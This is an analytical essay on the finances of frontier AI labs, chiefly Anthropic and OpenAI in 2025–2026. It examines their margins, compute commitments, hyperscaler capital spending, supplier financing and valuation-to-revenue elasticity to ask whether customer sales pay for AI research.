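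Gross margin is a better guide than operating margin to whether extra sales leave money for research, although it makes Anthropic's sales look more profitable by leaving out partner fees. A lab with a negative gross margin would lose money on each sale, so more customers would leave it less money for training. Operating margin shows whether a company can sustain its current rate of research without new outside funding.

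OpenAI reports an adjusted operating margin to its investors. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which describes documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, reports a loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of −109%. ANI's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises to USD 10 billion* calls this an adjusted loss, so Anthropic's adjusted profit of $2.5 billion is a closer comparison than the $567 million Anthropic loss that newspapers have used. The two companies may adjust their figures differently, but no plausible difference would close a gap of more than $13 billion.

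OpenAI's margin improved a good deal from −150% in the second quarter, but its costs still rose more in dollars (about $4.1 billion) than its revenue did ($3.3 billion).

OpenAI's results were worse in 2025, with revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The journalist Ed Zitron made the accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Nearly half of OpenAI's spending went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

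### How other labs compare

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. These figures imply a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, with a little over $8 billion each for research and serving.

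Two smaller Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* compares these accounts with leaked 2025 figures for Anthropic. In the leaked figures, Anthropic's spending on serving and research compute totaled $6.8 billion, reasonably close to the $7.3 billion for all compute that Mint later took from Anthropic's prospectus.

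Marketing and partner costs aren't available for every lab, so this table subtracts only serving costs from revenue. All the ratios are therefore too high, but in the same way.

| | Revenue | Serving cost | Research compute | Ratio before marketing and partner costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | $183 million | 0.10 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | $142 million | 0.11 |
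| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $1.02 billion | $1.20 billion | 0.12 |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 (leaked) | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 0.44 |
| OpenAI, 2025 (rough) | $13.1 billion | $8.3 billion | $8.3 billion | 0.6 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $2.38 billion | $5.93 billion | 2.3 |

In early 2025, Anthropic depended on investors about as heavily as two companies with a small fraction of its sales. OpenAI was probably closer to covering its own costs than Anthropic that year. Only one company had a ratio above 1, in a single half-year when its machines were running at full capacity. This shows that customers can pay for research compute at a frontier lab, but it's weak evidence that they usually will.

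OpenAI's position is weaker partly because most of its users pay nothing. It told investors that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of those who use it each week, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Serving the other 91.5% still takes compute. OpenAI has started to show them advertisements, but it is unclear how much revenue these bring in.

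Research compute may not account for all of OpenAI's recent losses. If OpenAI spreads its $50 billion budget for 2026 evenly over the year, it spends $12.5 billion a quarter. If two-thirds of that went to research, research compute would have cost about $8.3 billion in the third quarter, less than that quarter's loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI would then have lost money that quarter even without research compute. The even spread is a guess, but the result suggests that the company's salaries and other costs also depend on outside capital.

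### Why the two companies' revenues don't compare

Anthropic and OpenAI record sales through cloud companies differently. When a customer spends $1 on a model this way, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own share, which was 20 cents in an example from *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI’s revenue, but hasn’t yet eclipsed it* (Albergotti, 2026). One of Albergotti's sources put the effect of this difference at up to $8 billion a year at OpenAI's pace of sales in April.

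To compare the companies, one could subtract the partners' share from Anthropic's revenue. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) calculates that Anthropic pays cloud companies about 16% of each dollar it earns through them. The fees would be about $1.3 billion for the first half of 2026, when 48% of its revenue came through them. But Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg's reading of the prospectus, reports that fees to partners, including cloud companies, rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Either the cloud companies' share has risen or other partners also receive substantial fees. Depending on which figure one uses, Anthropic's revenue for the half-year falls from $16.3 billion to between $13.6 billion and $15.0 billion.

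OpenAI's revenue for the same half-year was about $12.4 billion, based on second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter. Anthropic was still ahead, but by much less than the published figures suggest. The self-financing ratio is the same whether Anthropic's accountants subtract partner fees from revenue or list them as a cost, because the fees are deducted before the division either way.

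The different methods caused confusion in the autumn. In late September, press reports put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. On October 8, Reuters reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure for September was almost $50 billion. A person familiar with the matter said the higher number came mainly from an attempt to match Anthropic's method. According to Business Today (2026), investors had heard that revenue had grown by 70% and applied that growth to an August figure of $40 billion, which gives $68 billion.

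The corrected figure fits the accounts better. Revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter is an average pace of $40 billion a year, and a company growing by half in a quarter would end that quarter well above its average. Using $70 billion would have overstated how much training OpenAI's customers could pay for by 40%.

According to OnlyCFO, Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of metered fees by 13 and adding 12 times its current monthly subscription revenue. A busy four weeks can raise the figure a lot because metered use brings in most of the revenue.

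### More customers, or more from each

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it was a year earlier. Most of the growth probably came from existing customers.

The evidence is net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers paid a year apart. Anthropic's figure covers everyone who paid it at least $1 in the third quarter of 2025, except Pro and Max subscribers, and counts those who left as paying nothing. The result was about 900%, so the group was paying about nine times as much a year later.

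Anthropic had revenue of about $1.4 billion in that earlier quarter. If none of it came from Pro and Max, revenue from the old customers grew from $1.4 billion to $12.4 billion, which is 71% of the company's revenue growth. If a third of it came from Pro and Max, the old customers account for 47% of the growth. A fair range for their share is between half and seven-tenths. New customers and Pro and Max subscribers supplied the rest.

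The figure is an average weighted by spending, so a few very large customers could account for much of it. It also hides some of the growth in users within organisations. A bank that starts with one team of programmers and then gives Claude to all its staff counts as an existing customer paying more, though most of the users are new.

A rise in the number of large customers doesn't necessarily mean wider uptake, because existing customers may be spending more. The number of Anthropic customers who brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* gives more than 1,500 for the end of 2025, so nearly all of the rise came in the following nine months. If spending rises ninefold,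 a customer who used to pay $12,000 a year crosses the $100,000 threshold. The share of these large customers using both Anthropic's platform for developers and at least one of its own applications also rose, from about 30% at the end of 2025 to more than half in the third quarter of 2026.

These 11,900 customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74%, of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest, or roughly $230 each. So Anthropic's ability to pay for research depends far more on whether these large customers keep giving Claude more work than on how many people try it.

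This makes the revenue easier to lose. Two customers supplied 24% of it in 2025. The concentration is falling, as the five largest supplied about 25% over the first nine months of 2026 and 21% in the third quarter. But most customers pay by use and can cut their spending at once. Sacra cites the legal software company Spellbook, which moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a product for lawyers. Anthropic also estimates that 5–7% of its revenue over those nine months came from customers who broke its rules. OnlyCFO thinks these were mainly companies using Claude's output to improve their own models. If so, some of the sales that fund Anthropic's training also help its rivals train.

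OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, while the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who pay rose only slightly. Most of the increase must have come from some combination of higher spending per customer, sales to businesses and advertising.

Most of the two labs' growth was probably new spending on AI, not revenue that one took from the other. Anthropic grew by 47% in that quarter and OpenAI by almost the same, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Two of the largest sellers can't both have grown that much mainly by taking revenue from each other. Both may have taken customers from smaller labs, though, and firms that use both may have moved work back and forth.

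### How long a model earns

Model versions released in the six months to the end of September brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to the prospectus passage that OnlyCFO quotes. Ordinary software companies, by contrast, can sell a product for years after writing it.

This casts doubt on the gross margin of 85%. If a lab must keep developing new models to keep its customers, some of its research is a cost of staying in business. That's why OnlyCFO moved half of the research budget into the cost of serving customers, which cut the margin to 55.5%. OnlyCFO acknowledges that the choice of half is arbitrary. Moving the whole budget would leave a margin of about 26%, and partner fees and marketing would take most of that.

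The new versions seem to have earned money quickly enough to recover their cost even if they last a year or less. They brought in over 80% of the quarter's revenue, or at least $13.6 billion. If Anthropic kept 66% of this after serving customers, as it did in the first half of the year, the new versions left about $9 billion in three months. By comparison, Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on research compute in the whole of the previous half-year. The expensive short-term compute may have lowered the margin, however, and the new versions also relied partly on earlier research.

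The 80% figure also doesn't mean that Anthropic would lose four-fifths of its revenue in six months if it stopped training. Many customers switch to the newest version because it is better or cheaper. Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% from Opus 5. Without the new version, some customers would have kept paying for the old one. How long they stayed would depend mostly on other labs. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. A lab that stopped training while its rivals continued might lose its customers fast, but if all the labs stopped, each might keep most of its customers for a long time.

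Also, not every new version requires a new training run from scratch. Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as separate products, though they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The most expensive part of a model may continue to generate revenue through several versions, in which case the figure understates how long the investment lasts.

Shareholders care a great deal whether research wins new revenue or only protects existing revenue. The difference matters less for the speed of AI development, because labs train better models in both cases. Competition therefore gives labs a reason to spend on research whether or not sales cover the cost. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget in 2026, after a year in which its customers paid for perhaps half of its research compute.

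## Why spending runs ahead of revenue, and who pays

OpenAI's compute budget looks modest next to what the owners of the data centres are spending. The four largest hyperscalers are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, which builds mainly for its own use. Their combined forecasts of capital expenditure for 2026 rose from just over $640 billion in January to about $725 billion after first-quarter results. By late October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the total at $720–740 billion, nearly three times what the four companies spent in 2024.

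AI labs earn only a small fraction of what is spent on AI hardware, which is the most serious objection to the idea that AI sales pay for AI progress. If most of the money for hardware comes from someone other than customers, making AI easier to sell might hardly change how much hardware there is.

### Infrastructure spending against AI revenue

The four companies spent $496.7 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Over the same months, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and OpenAI about $22 billion, so the four companies' capital expenditure was roughly nine times the two labs' combined revenue.

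The ratio would be even higher if it included the labs' own compute bills, but that would count the same machines twice. When Amazon buys a chip and rents it to Anthropic, the chip appears in Amazon's capital expenditure and the rent appears in Anthropic's costs. Revenue can also be counted twice. When a customer pays for Claude through Amazon, Anthropic receives revenue and pays some of it back to Amazon as rent, which Amazon reports as cloud revenue. So one can compare capital expenditure with the labs' sales or with the cloud companies' sales, but not with their sum.

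Even without double counting, nine to one exaggerates the gap, because some of the spending has little to do with AI labs. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure in the third quarter, by Fitzgerald's figures. That business has many customers besides Anthropic. Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business together had revenue of nearly $77 billion in that quarter, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

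The machines also last for years. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its infrastructure spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years. If the same split holds for all four companies and a data centre lasts 20 years, $730 billion of spending works out to about $92 billion a year while the servers last. At the third-quarter rate, the two labs' revenue is $108 billion a year.

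On this basis, the labs' customers seem almost able to pay for the 2026 construction. But the $92 billion leaves out electricity, staff and interest, and the companies will keep building in 2027. Bank of America expects hyperscalers to spend up to $1,163 billion that year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). By the same method, spending that much would add another $147 billion a year in costs. The objection still holds after these corrections, though the gap is much smaller than nine to one.

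### Older businesses, shares and bonds

Most of the hyperscalers' money comes from businesses they already had, such as advertising, online retail, office software and ordinary cloud services. The Turkish report lists the four companies' operating cash flow alongside what they invested.

| First nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $401.7 billion | $498.0 billion |
| Capital expenditure | $257.4 billion | $496.7 billion |
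| Left over | $144.3 billion | $1.3 billion |

The AI labs supplied little of this cash. Anthropic spent about $19 billion on compute in those nine months, and OpenAI would have spent about $38 billion if it spread its annual budget evenly. Even if both labs had paid all of that to these four companies, the payments would equal about 11% of the companies' operating cash, before subtracting the companies' cost of running the machines.

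Capital expenditure rose by $239 billion year over year, while operating cash rose by only $96 billion. The companies covered the other $143 billion with cash they would previously have had left over. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. Shareholders are therefore paying for much of the construction by forgoing money they would otherwise have received.

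That source has nearly run out. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their operations brought in, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. A year earlier, their operations brought in $36.4 billion more than they spent. Only Microsoft still had cash left over.

The companies are now turning to outside investors. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the software company Oracle also issued $218 billion in bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports. But Bank of America forecasts that outside investors will need to cover only $163 billion in 2027, or 14% of the total.

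Meta's older business, advertising, currently pays for its AI research. Meta trains its own Muse models and expects capital expenditure of $135–145 billion in 2026, but it told investors that Muse will become profitable only once its revenue reaches scale and it costs much less to run. If Muse became 1% more attractive to customers, Meta's research budget would barely change. Google is in a similar position, although its cloud business gives it far more AI revenue. The link between AI sales and research money should be strongest at labs with no older business, which also depend most on outside capital.

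### Leases and supplier finance

Some of the money for Anthropic's chips comes from lenders who never lend to Anthropic. On October 26 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a company that exists only for this deal. It will borrow the money, buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, whose rent will repay the lenders. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) describes an earlier deal on similar lines for $35 billion. (Anthropic's lease payments already appear among its own commitments, so the lenders' $63 billion shouldn't be added to them.)

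Lenders might hesitate to rely on rent from one young company, so Broadcom guarantees part of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom covers the difference, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). For example, if Anthropic defaulted with $60 billion outstanding, the guarantee would cover lenders up to $43.5 billion. If the used chips sold for $30 billion, Broadcom would pay the lenders $13.5 billion and they would lose the remaining $16.5 billion.

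The guarantee makes the loans safer by moving risk to Broadcom. Broadcom would lose more if the price of used chips fell, which would probably happen just when AI labs couldn't pay their rent. The chips are Google's TPUs, which Broadcom produces, and an analyst at the ratings agency KBRA noted that they would be harder to re-lease than Nvidia's because fewer customers can use them. Moody's, another ratings agency, warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it did several such deals in quick succession.

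Under a March 2026 agreement, Anthropic can also borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom to cover lease payments, by issuing convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can swap for shares. Google and Amazon have offered up to $20 billion and $15 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it sold another $26 billion of them privately to six companies that make chips or rent them out: AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC.

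Public investors put in more than the suppliers did. The Tech Portal reports that the public sale raised $81.3 billion, though some of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

### Amazon's money and Anthropic's rent

Critics call deals of this kind circular financing, because a supplier invests in a customer that then buys from the supplier. Amazon's dealings with Anthropic are a good example:

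1. Amazon put $8 billion into Anthropic's convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, as Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's own accounts. By October 2026 it had invested about $18 billion and had promised up to $15 billion more under certain conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026).
2. Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the machines.
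3. As Amazon delivers compute, it also opens a line of credit to Anthropic. So Anthropic can borrow more from its supplier as its supplier gives it more to pay for.
4. Anthropic pays Amazon, which reports the money as cloud revenue and builds more data centres.
5. Anthropic uses the machines to train Claude and serve customers. Amazon resells Claude to some of those customers and keeps a fee.
6. If Anthropic prospers, so does Amazon's stake, which was worth more than $100 billion when the shares began trading.

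Customers from outside the circle don't appear until the fifth step. Even without them, Amazon could report growing cloud sales for a while. If it invests $10 billion in a lab that spends all of it on renting Amazon's machines, Amazon's sales rise by $10 billion, although it has in effect traded machine time for shares. So a cloud company's sales to labs it has invested in are poor evidence of demand for AI.

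The lab's own revenue is better evidence. Anthropic receives Amazon's investment as capital and spends it as a cost, so the money never counts as Anthropic's revenue. The circle could inflate that revenue only if investors also bought Claude to support the company. Some investors are customers, and Microsoft has been a very large one. Anthropic doesn't name its biggest customers, but the top five supplied only about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Even if all five were investors, which is unlikely, most of Anthropic's revenue would probably still come from customers who aren't.

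Amazon's investment also falls well short of what Anthropic owes Amazon. If Anthropic received the whole $33 billion, it would cover 30% of the $110 billion minimum. Google has invested $23 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. The full $43 billion would cover 38% of the minimum of $114.5 billion that Anthropic owes Google. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic had also spent very little of its investors' money by the middle of 2026.

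In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) takes a much harsher view. He argues that an ordinary investor presses a young company to spend less on infrastructure, but an investor who also sells the infrastructure gains from the spending. High training costs then help justify a higher valuation, and the next round of investment pays for even higher costs. He attributes the supposed need for huge training runs largely to this arrangement, which he expects to collapse.

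Grogan is right about the incentive, which is a reason to doubt that suppliers' funding depends only on AI sales. But he was writing in March 2026, and Anthropic's results since then don't fit his account well. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which would be odd for a company that had stopped spending carefully on compute. Its quarterly revenue also rose from $4.7 billion to $17.0 billion in the six months after he wrote. Suppliers' money may have helped Anthropic get the machines early, but suppliers didn't pay for most of those sales.

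### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic listed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in its amended prospectus of November 10, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026).

Other published totals differ because they come from different dates and count different things. In September, Reuters reported a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, based on a confidential draft. The October prospectus left the total blank, and several newspapers added up the contracts in it. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* gives the New York Times's tally of up to $807 billion. Anthropic gave a total of $895.4 billion on November 2 and raised it slightly eight days later. Neither official total includes the $150–175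 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026).

Purchase commitments make up about $320 billion of the $895.4 billion, and leases presumably account for most of the rest. The leases have grown because Anthropic wants to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips itself and puts them in data centres that other companies run.

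Anthropic can't easily get out of most of these contracts. The table gives the largest ones with stated amounts, from Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | about $161.2 billion | Only after a default |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | Only if Google seriously breaks the contract |
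| Amazon | at least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | Only for a serious breach, or for capacity not yet delivered |
| Nscale | up to $44.6 billion | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | about $41.3 billion | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

SpaceXAI's contract is the only large deal that Anthropic can cancel simply because it no longer wants the machines. It is about 15% of all the deals that Tom's Hardware counts. That roughly agrees with Reuters' earlier finding, repeated in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), that about 80% of Anthropic's commitments by value were either non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Still, the right to cancel is valuable because the contract will cost about $37 billion a year at full delivery,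 more than half of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter.

Anthropic has committed to spend far more than its customers have committed to pay it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that, at the end of June, customers had contracted to buy about $10.8 billion of services that Anthropic had not yet delivered. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments on the same date were $265.6 billion, not counting leases.

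The $900.9 billion is about 13 times Anthropic's annualised third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, but the payments are spread over nearly two decades. Anthropic expects to pay $451.6 billion of it before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). After the $70.7 billion due in the first year, that leaves $381 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year.

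The first year's payments alone slightly exceed Anthropic's current annual pace of revenue. To earn $1.72 for each dollar of those payments, its ratio in the third quarter, Anthropic would need about $122 billion in revenue over the year. Growth of about 25% a quarter would be enough. Revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, much more slowly than in the quarter before.

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, its money would last until some time in 2030, by a rough estimate. Its costs other than compute are about $23 billion a year, excluding a one-off donation charge. It would fall about $26 billion short in the first year and $72 billion short in each year after that. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and expected about $85 billion more from the share sale before it raised the price. The estimate leaves out interest, new contracts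 and the chance to cancel old ones, and it counts pay in shares as cash.

Anthropic could therefore survive a long period of disappointing revenue, mainly because investors gave it so much money before it needed any. But it could not fund its plans from current revenue. Understanding AI (2026) estimates that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for its commitments to pay off.

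The suppliers are also making commitments. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet as reporting $924 billion of future purchases at the end of September, slightly more than Anthropic's total. Some of those purchases will probably be for capacity that Alphabet rents to Anthropic. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Alphabet would still owe its own suppliers.

### Which comes first, the compute or the sales?

Anthropic ordered much of the compute it used in the second quarter of 2026 about 12 to 18 months ahead. In the first quarter of 2025, around the time of those orders, its revenue was $376 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Its compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was $5.6 billion, about 15 times as much, so no supplier could have expected Anthropic's customers of early 2025 to pay it.

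Earlier capital therefore made the later sales possible. Investors' money also made the compute order credible, but revenue from customers largely paid for it. This was possible because Anthropic pays for most compute as suppliers make it available, and its revenue had reached $11.6 billion by the time the bill arrived.

Revenue can also buy compute much faster. In the third quarter, short-term contracts made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending. Anthropic signed its contracts with SpaceXAI between May and October 2026 and expected full delivery by December. Delivery could be this quick because SpaceXAI already owned the machines.

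Renting existing machines is faster, but it increases the total computing power available for AI only if those machines would otherwise have stood idle or if high rents persuade someone to build more. Building new chips and data centres takes a year or more.

Friar's figures for OpenAI, from January 2026, illustrate how hard it is to find the direction of cause.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
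| Compute | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | about 1.9 GW |
| Annualised revenue | $2 billion | $6 billion | more than $20 billion |
| Revenue per gigawatt | $10 billion | $10 billion | about $10.5 billion |

We would expect revenue to stay at $10 billion per gigawatt if OpenAI could sell everything its machines produced at a steady price, or if it set its compute budget in proportion to its sales.

The usual test, checking whether revenue or compute grew first, can't separate such explanations here because both roughly tripled each year. Revenue growth in 2024 matches compute growth in 2025 about as well as it matches compute growth in 2024, and compute growth in 2024 matches revenue growth in 2025 about equally well.

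Anthropic's figures are more useful because its revenue grew much faster than its compute costs. In the second quarter of 2026, revenue was up 1,368% from a year earlier, while compute costs were up only 300%. Extra machines can't explain most of the rise in revenue. Demand for the product grew, and Anthropic had little spare capacity to meet it.

It then ordered far more compute. Its minimum purchase commitments rose nearly fivefold, from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion at the end of June. Quarterly revenue rose almost sixfold over the same half-year, from roughly $2 billion to $11.6 billion. If sales had stayed at $2 billion a quarter, the company would have found it much harder to justify those orders or to find suppliers willing to accept them.

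This is the best evidence here that sales lead to more compute, but it comes from one company during one exceptional half-year. Investors were also investing heavily in Anthropic at the time, and better models could have attracted customers and investors separately. Orders also didn't slow when sales growth did. Between the end of June and late October, Anthropic committed to about $245 billion more in minimum payments, including leases.

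### Spending as a bet on future revenue

People who believe in the loop can reasonably reply that investors and suppliers expect to be repaid with money from the labs' customers. Revenue therefore still governs spending, but it is the revenue expected next year or in 2030. Anthropic's prospectus makes a similar point about the company's commitments: "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

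Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains that a lab erodes its margins if it buys too much compute and loses customers to rivals if it buys too little. Amodei said early in 2026 that if he expected sales to grow tenfold in a year and they grew only fivefold, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic's cash now gives it more room for error than that, but the company does depend on its sales forecast.

If forecasts govern spending, today's sales matter through what they do to the forecast, and the effect can be larger than one might expect. Take a planner who assumes that revenue will keep growing at last year's rate. Let R₀ be last year's revenue and R₁ this year's. The forecast for h years ahead is

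R₁ × (R₁/R₀)^h

R₁ is both the starting point and part of the growth rate, so raising it by 1% raises the forecast by about (1 + h)%. For compute that arrives in eighteen months, h is 1.5 and the forecast rises by about 2.5%.

Suppose revenue has grown from $10 billion to $30 billion. The planner expects $156 billion in eighteen months. If a more reliable product had brought this year's revenue to $31 billion, the same rule would give $169 billion, so the extra $1 billion in sales would add $13 billion to the forecast and perhaps several billion to the order for chips.

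Few real planners are so naive. One who knew that the extra billion came from a single improvement would keep the old growth rate and raise the forecast by only 3.3%, in line with sales. Another might leave the forecast unchanged, believing that AI will eventually do most office work whatever happens this year. The elasticity of spending to sales could plausibly lie anywhere from zero to 2.5, depending on what planners infer from sales. When sales fall slightly short of expectations, the next order can likewise shrink by more than the sales that were lost.

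The claim that all this spending is a bet on revenue may be impossible to disprove, because any investment looks like a bet on future revenue. OpenAI's investors in 2019 were also betting on revenue, even though the company had no product. The claim is useful only if news about sales changes how much people are willing to spend.

Some of Anthropic's contracts tie its financing terms to its revenue. The notes it can issue to Broadcom normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price. On $10 billion of notes, yearly interest would rise from $900 million to $1.3 billion, and Broadcom could convert the notes into shares worth about $11.8 billion. Google's promise of up to $20 billion more depends on performance targets, though it is unclear from the published accounts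 whether these concern sales.

So weaker sales would make at least some of Anthropic's capital more expensive. Under the Broadcom contract, Anthropic would keep the funding but pay more for it, and the higher price applies only below a threshold. An extra 1% of revenue could therefore matter a lot when Anthropic is close to the threshold, but it wouldn't change the terms when Anthropic is well above it.

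The reply is also weaker for the hyperscalers than for the labs. Alphabet expects to increase its capital expenditure significantly in 2027, and Microsoft lowered its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered late. Neither decision is much evidence of how a change in AI sales would affect spending. A company that fears losing its search business to a rival's AI may keep building even when its own AI products sell worse than expected.

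Commitments also make the loop weaken more slowly than it strengthens. A lab can rent more machines within months if sales rise, but its existing orders remain in place if sales fall. If Anthropic's customers used Claude less in 2027, most of the new chips would still arrive and Anthropic would still owe the money. Since it runs its compute as one pool, it could give the idle machines to its researchers. Weak sales might therefore leave it with more compute for training for a year or two, until it had to place smaller orders.

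## How investors respond to revenue

Anthropic could order machines long before it had the sales to pay for them, partly because investors had already given it so much money. By the middle of 2026, investors had put in $141 billion, while customers had paid about $21 billion since the company began. A small rise in sales could pay for a lot of compute if investors gave that money because of sales, but would pay for little if they had other reasons.

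On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026, Amodei explained why labs serve customers instead of using all their compute for training. Without revenue, he said, "they couldn't raise money, they couldn't do compute deals". OpenAI raised $1 billion without a product in 2019, but the sums are now about a hundred times larger.

### Anthropic's valuation and its sales

A company's valuation is the price new investors pay per share multiplied by the total number of shares. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach) gives the valuations for September 2025 and February 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced the May valuation along with its run rate. The earlier run rates come from Cheeky Pint and The Decoder. For November, the valuation comes from The Tech Portal's report of the share sale, and the run rate is four times third-quarter revenue.

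| | Valuation | Annualised revenue | Valuation divided by revenue | Elasticity since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $183 billion | about $5 billion | 37 | |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 | 0.7 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 | 0.8 |
| November 2026 | about $1,500 billion | $68 billion | 22 | 1.2 |

Revenue rose 13.6-fold from September 2025 to November 2026, and the valuation rose 8.2-fold. The ratio of their logarithms gives an elasticity of about 0.8. Investors paid $37 for each dollar of annual revenue at the start and $22 at the end. This decline is normal for a young company, because investors expect less further growth as it gets larger.

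The elasticity since May depends heavily on which valuation is used. The $1.5 trillion valuation includes shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet hold. On existing shares alone, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, which would lower the elasticity from 1.2 to 0.35. The shares then opened at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion, which would raise the elasticity to 2.

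The money Anthropic raises has grown roughly in proportion to its valuation. It raised $30 billion in February, $65 billion in May and about $105 billion in November, and new investors got 7–8% of the company each time. Between February and November, the size of the round grew 3.5-fold while annualised revenue grew 4.9-fold, so the elasticity of money raised with respect to revenue was also about 0.8.

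If that figure were causal, it would make the loop much stronger. Anthropic took in about $200 billion from investors in 2026 and $33 billion from customers in the first nine months, so customers supplied about a seventh of the total. If investors would have put in the same amount regardless of revenue, 1% more revenue would have raised Anthropic's funding by only 0.14%. If investors had instead put in 0.8% more for each 1% increase in revenue, funding would have risen by 0.83%, nearly six times as much.

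### Why 0.8 may be wrong

Better models could have attracted both customers and investors, without revenue influencing the investors. Investment also pays for the computers that make sales possible, so it can increase revenue. Anthropic chooses when to raise money, presumably when it has good news.

General enthusiasm for AI also affects valuations. If it alone would have doubled Anthropic's valuation over those fourteen months, the rise attributable to sales would be only 4.1-fold, and the elasticity would fall to 0.54.

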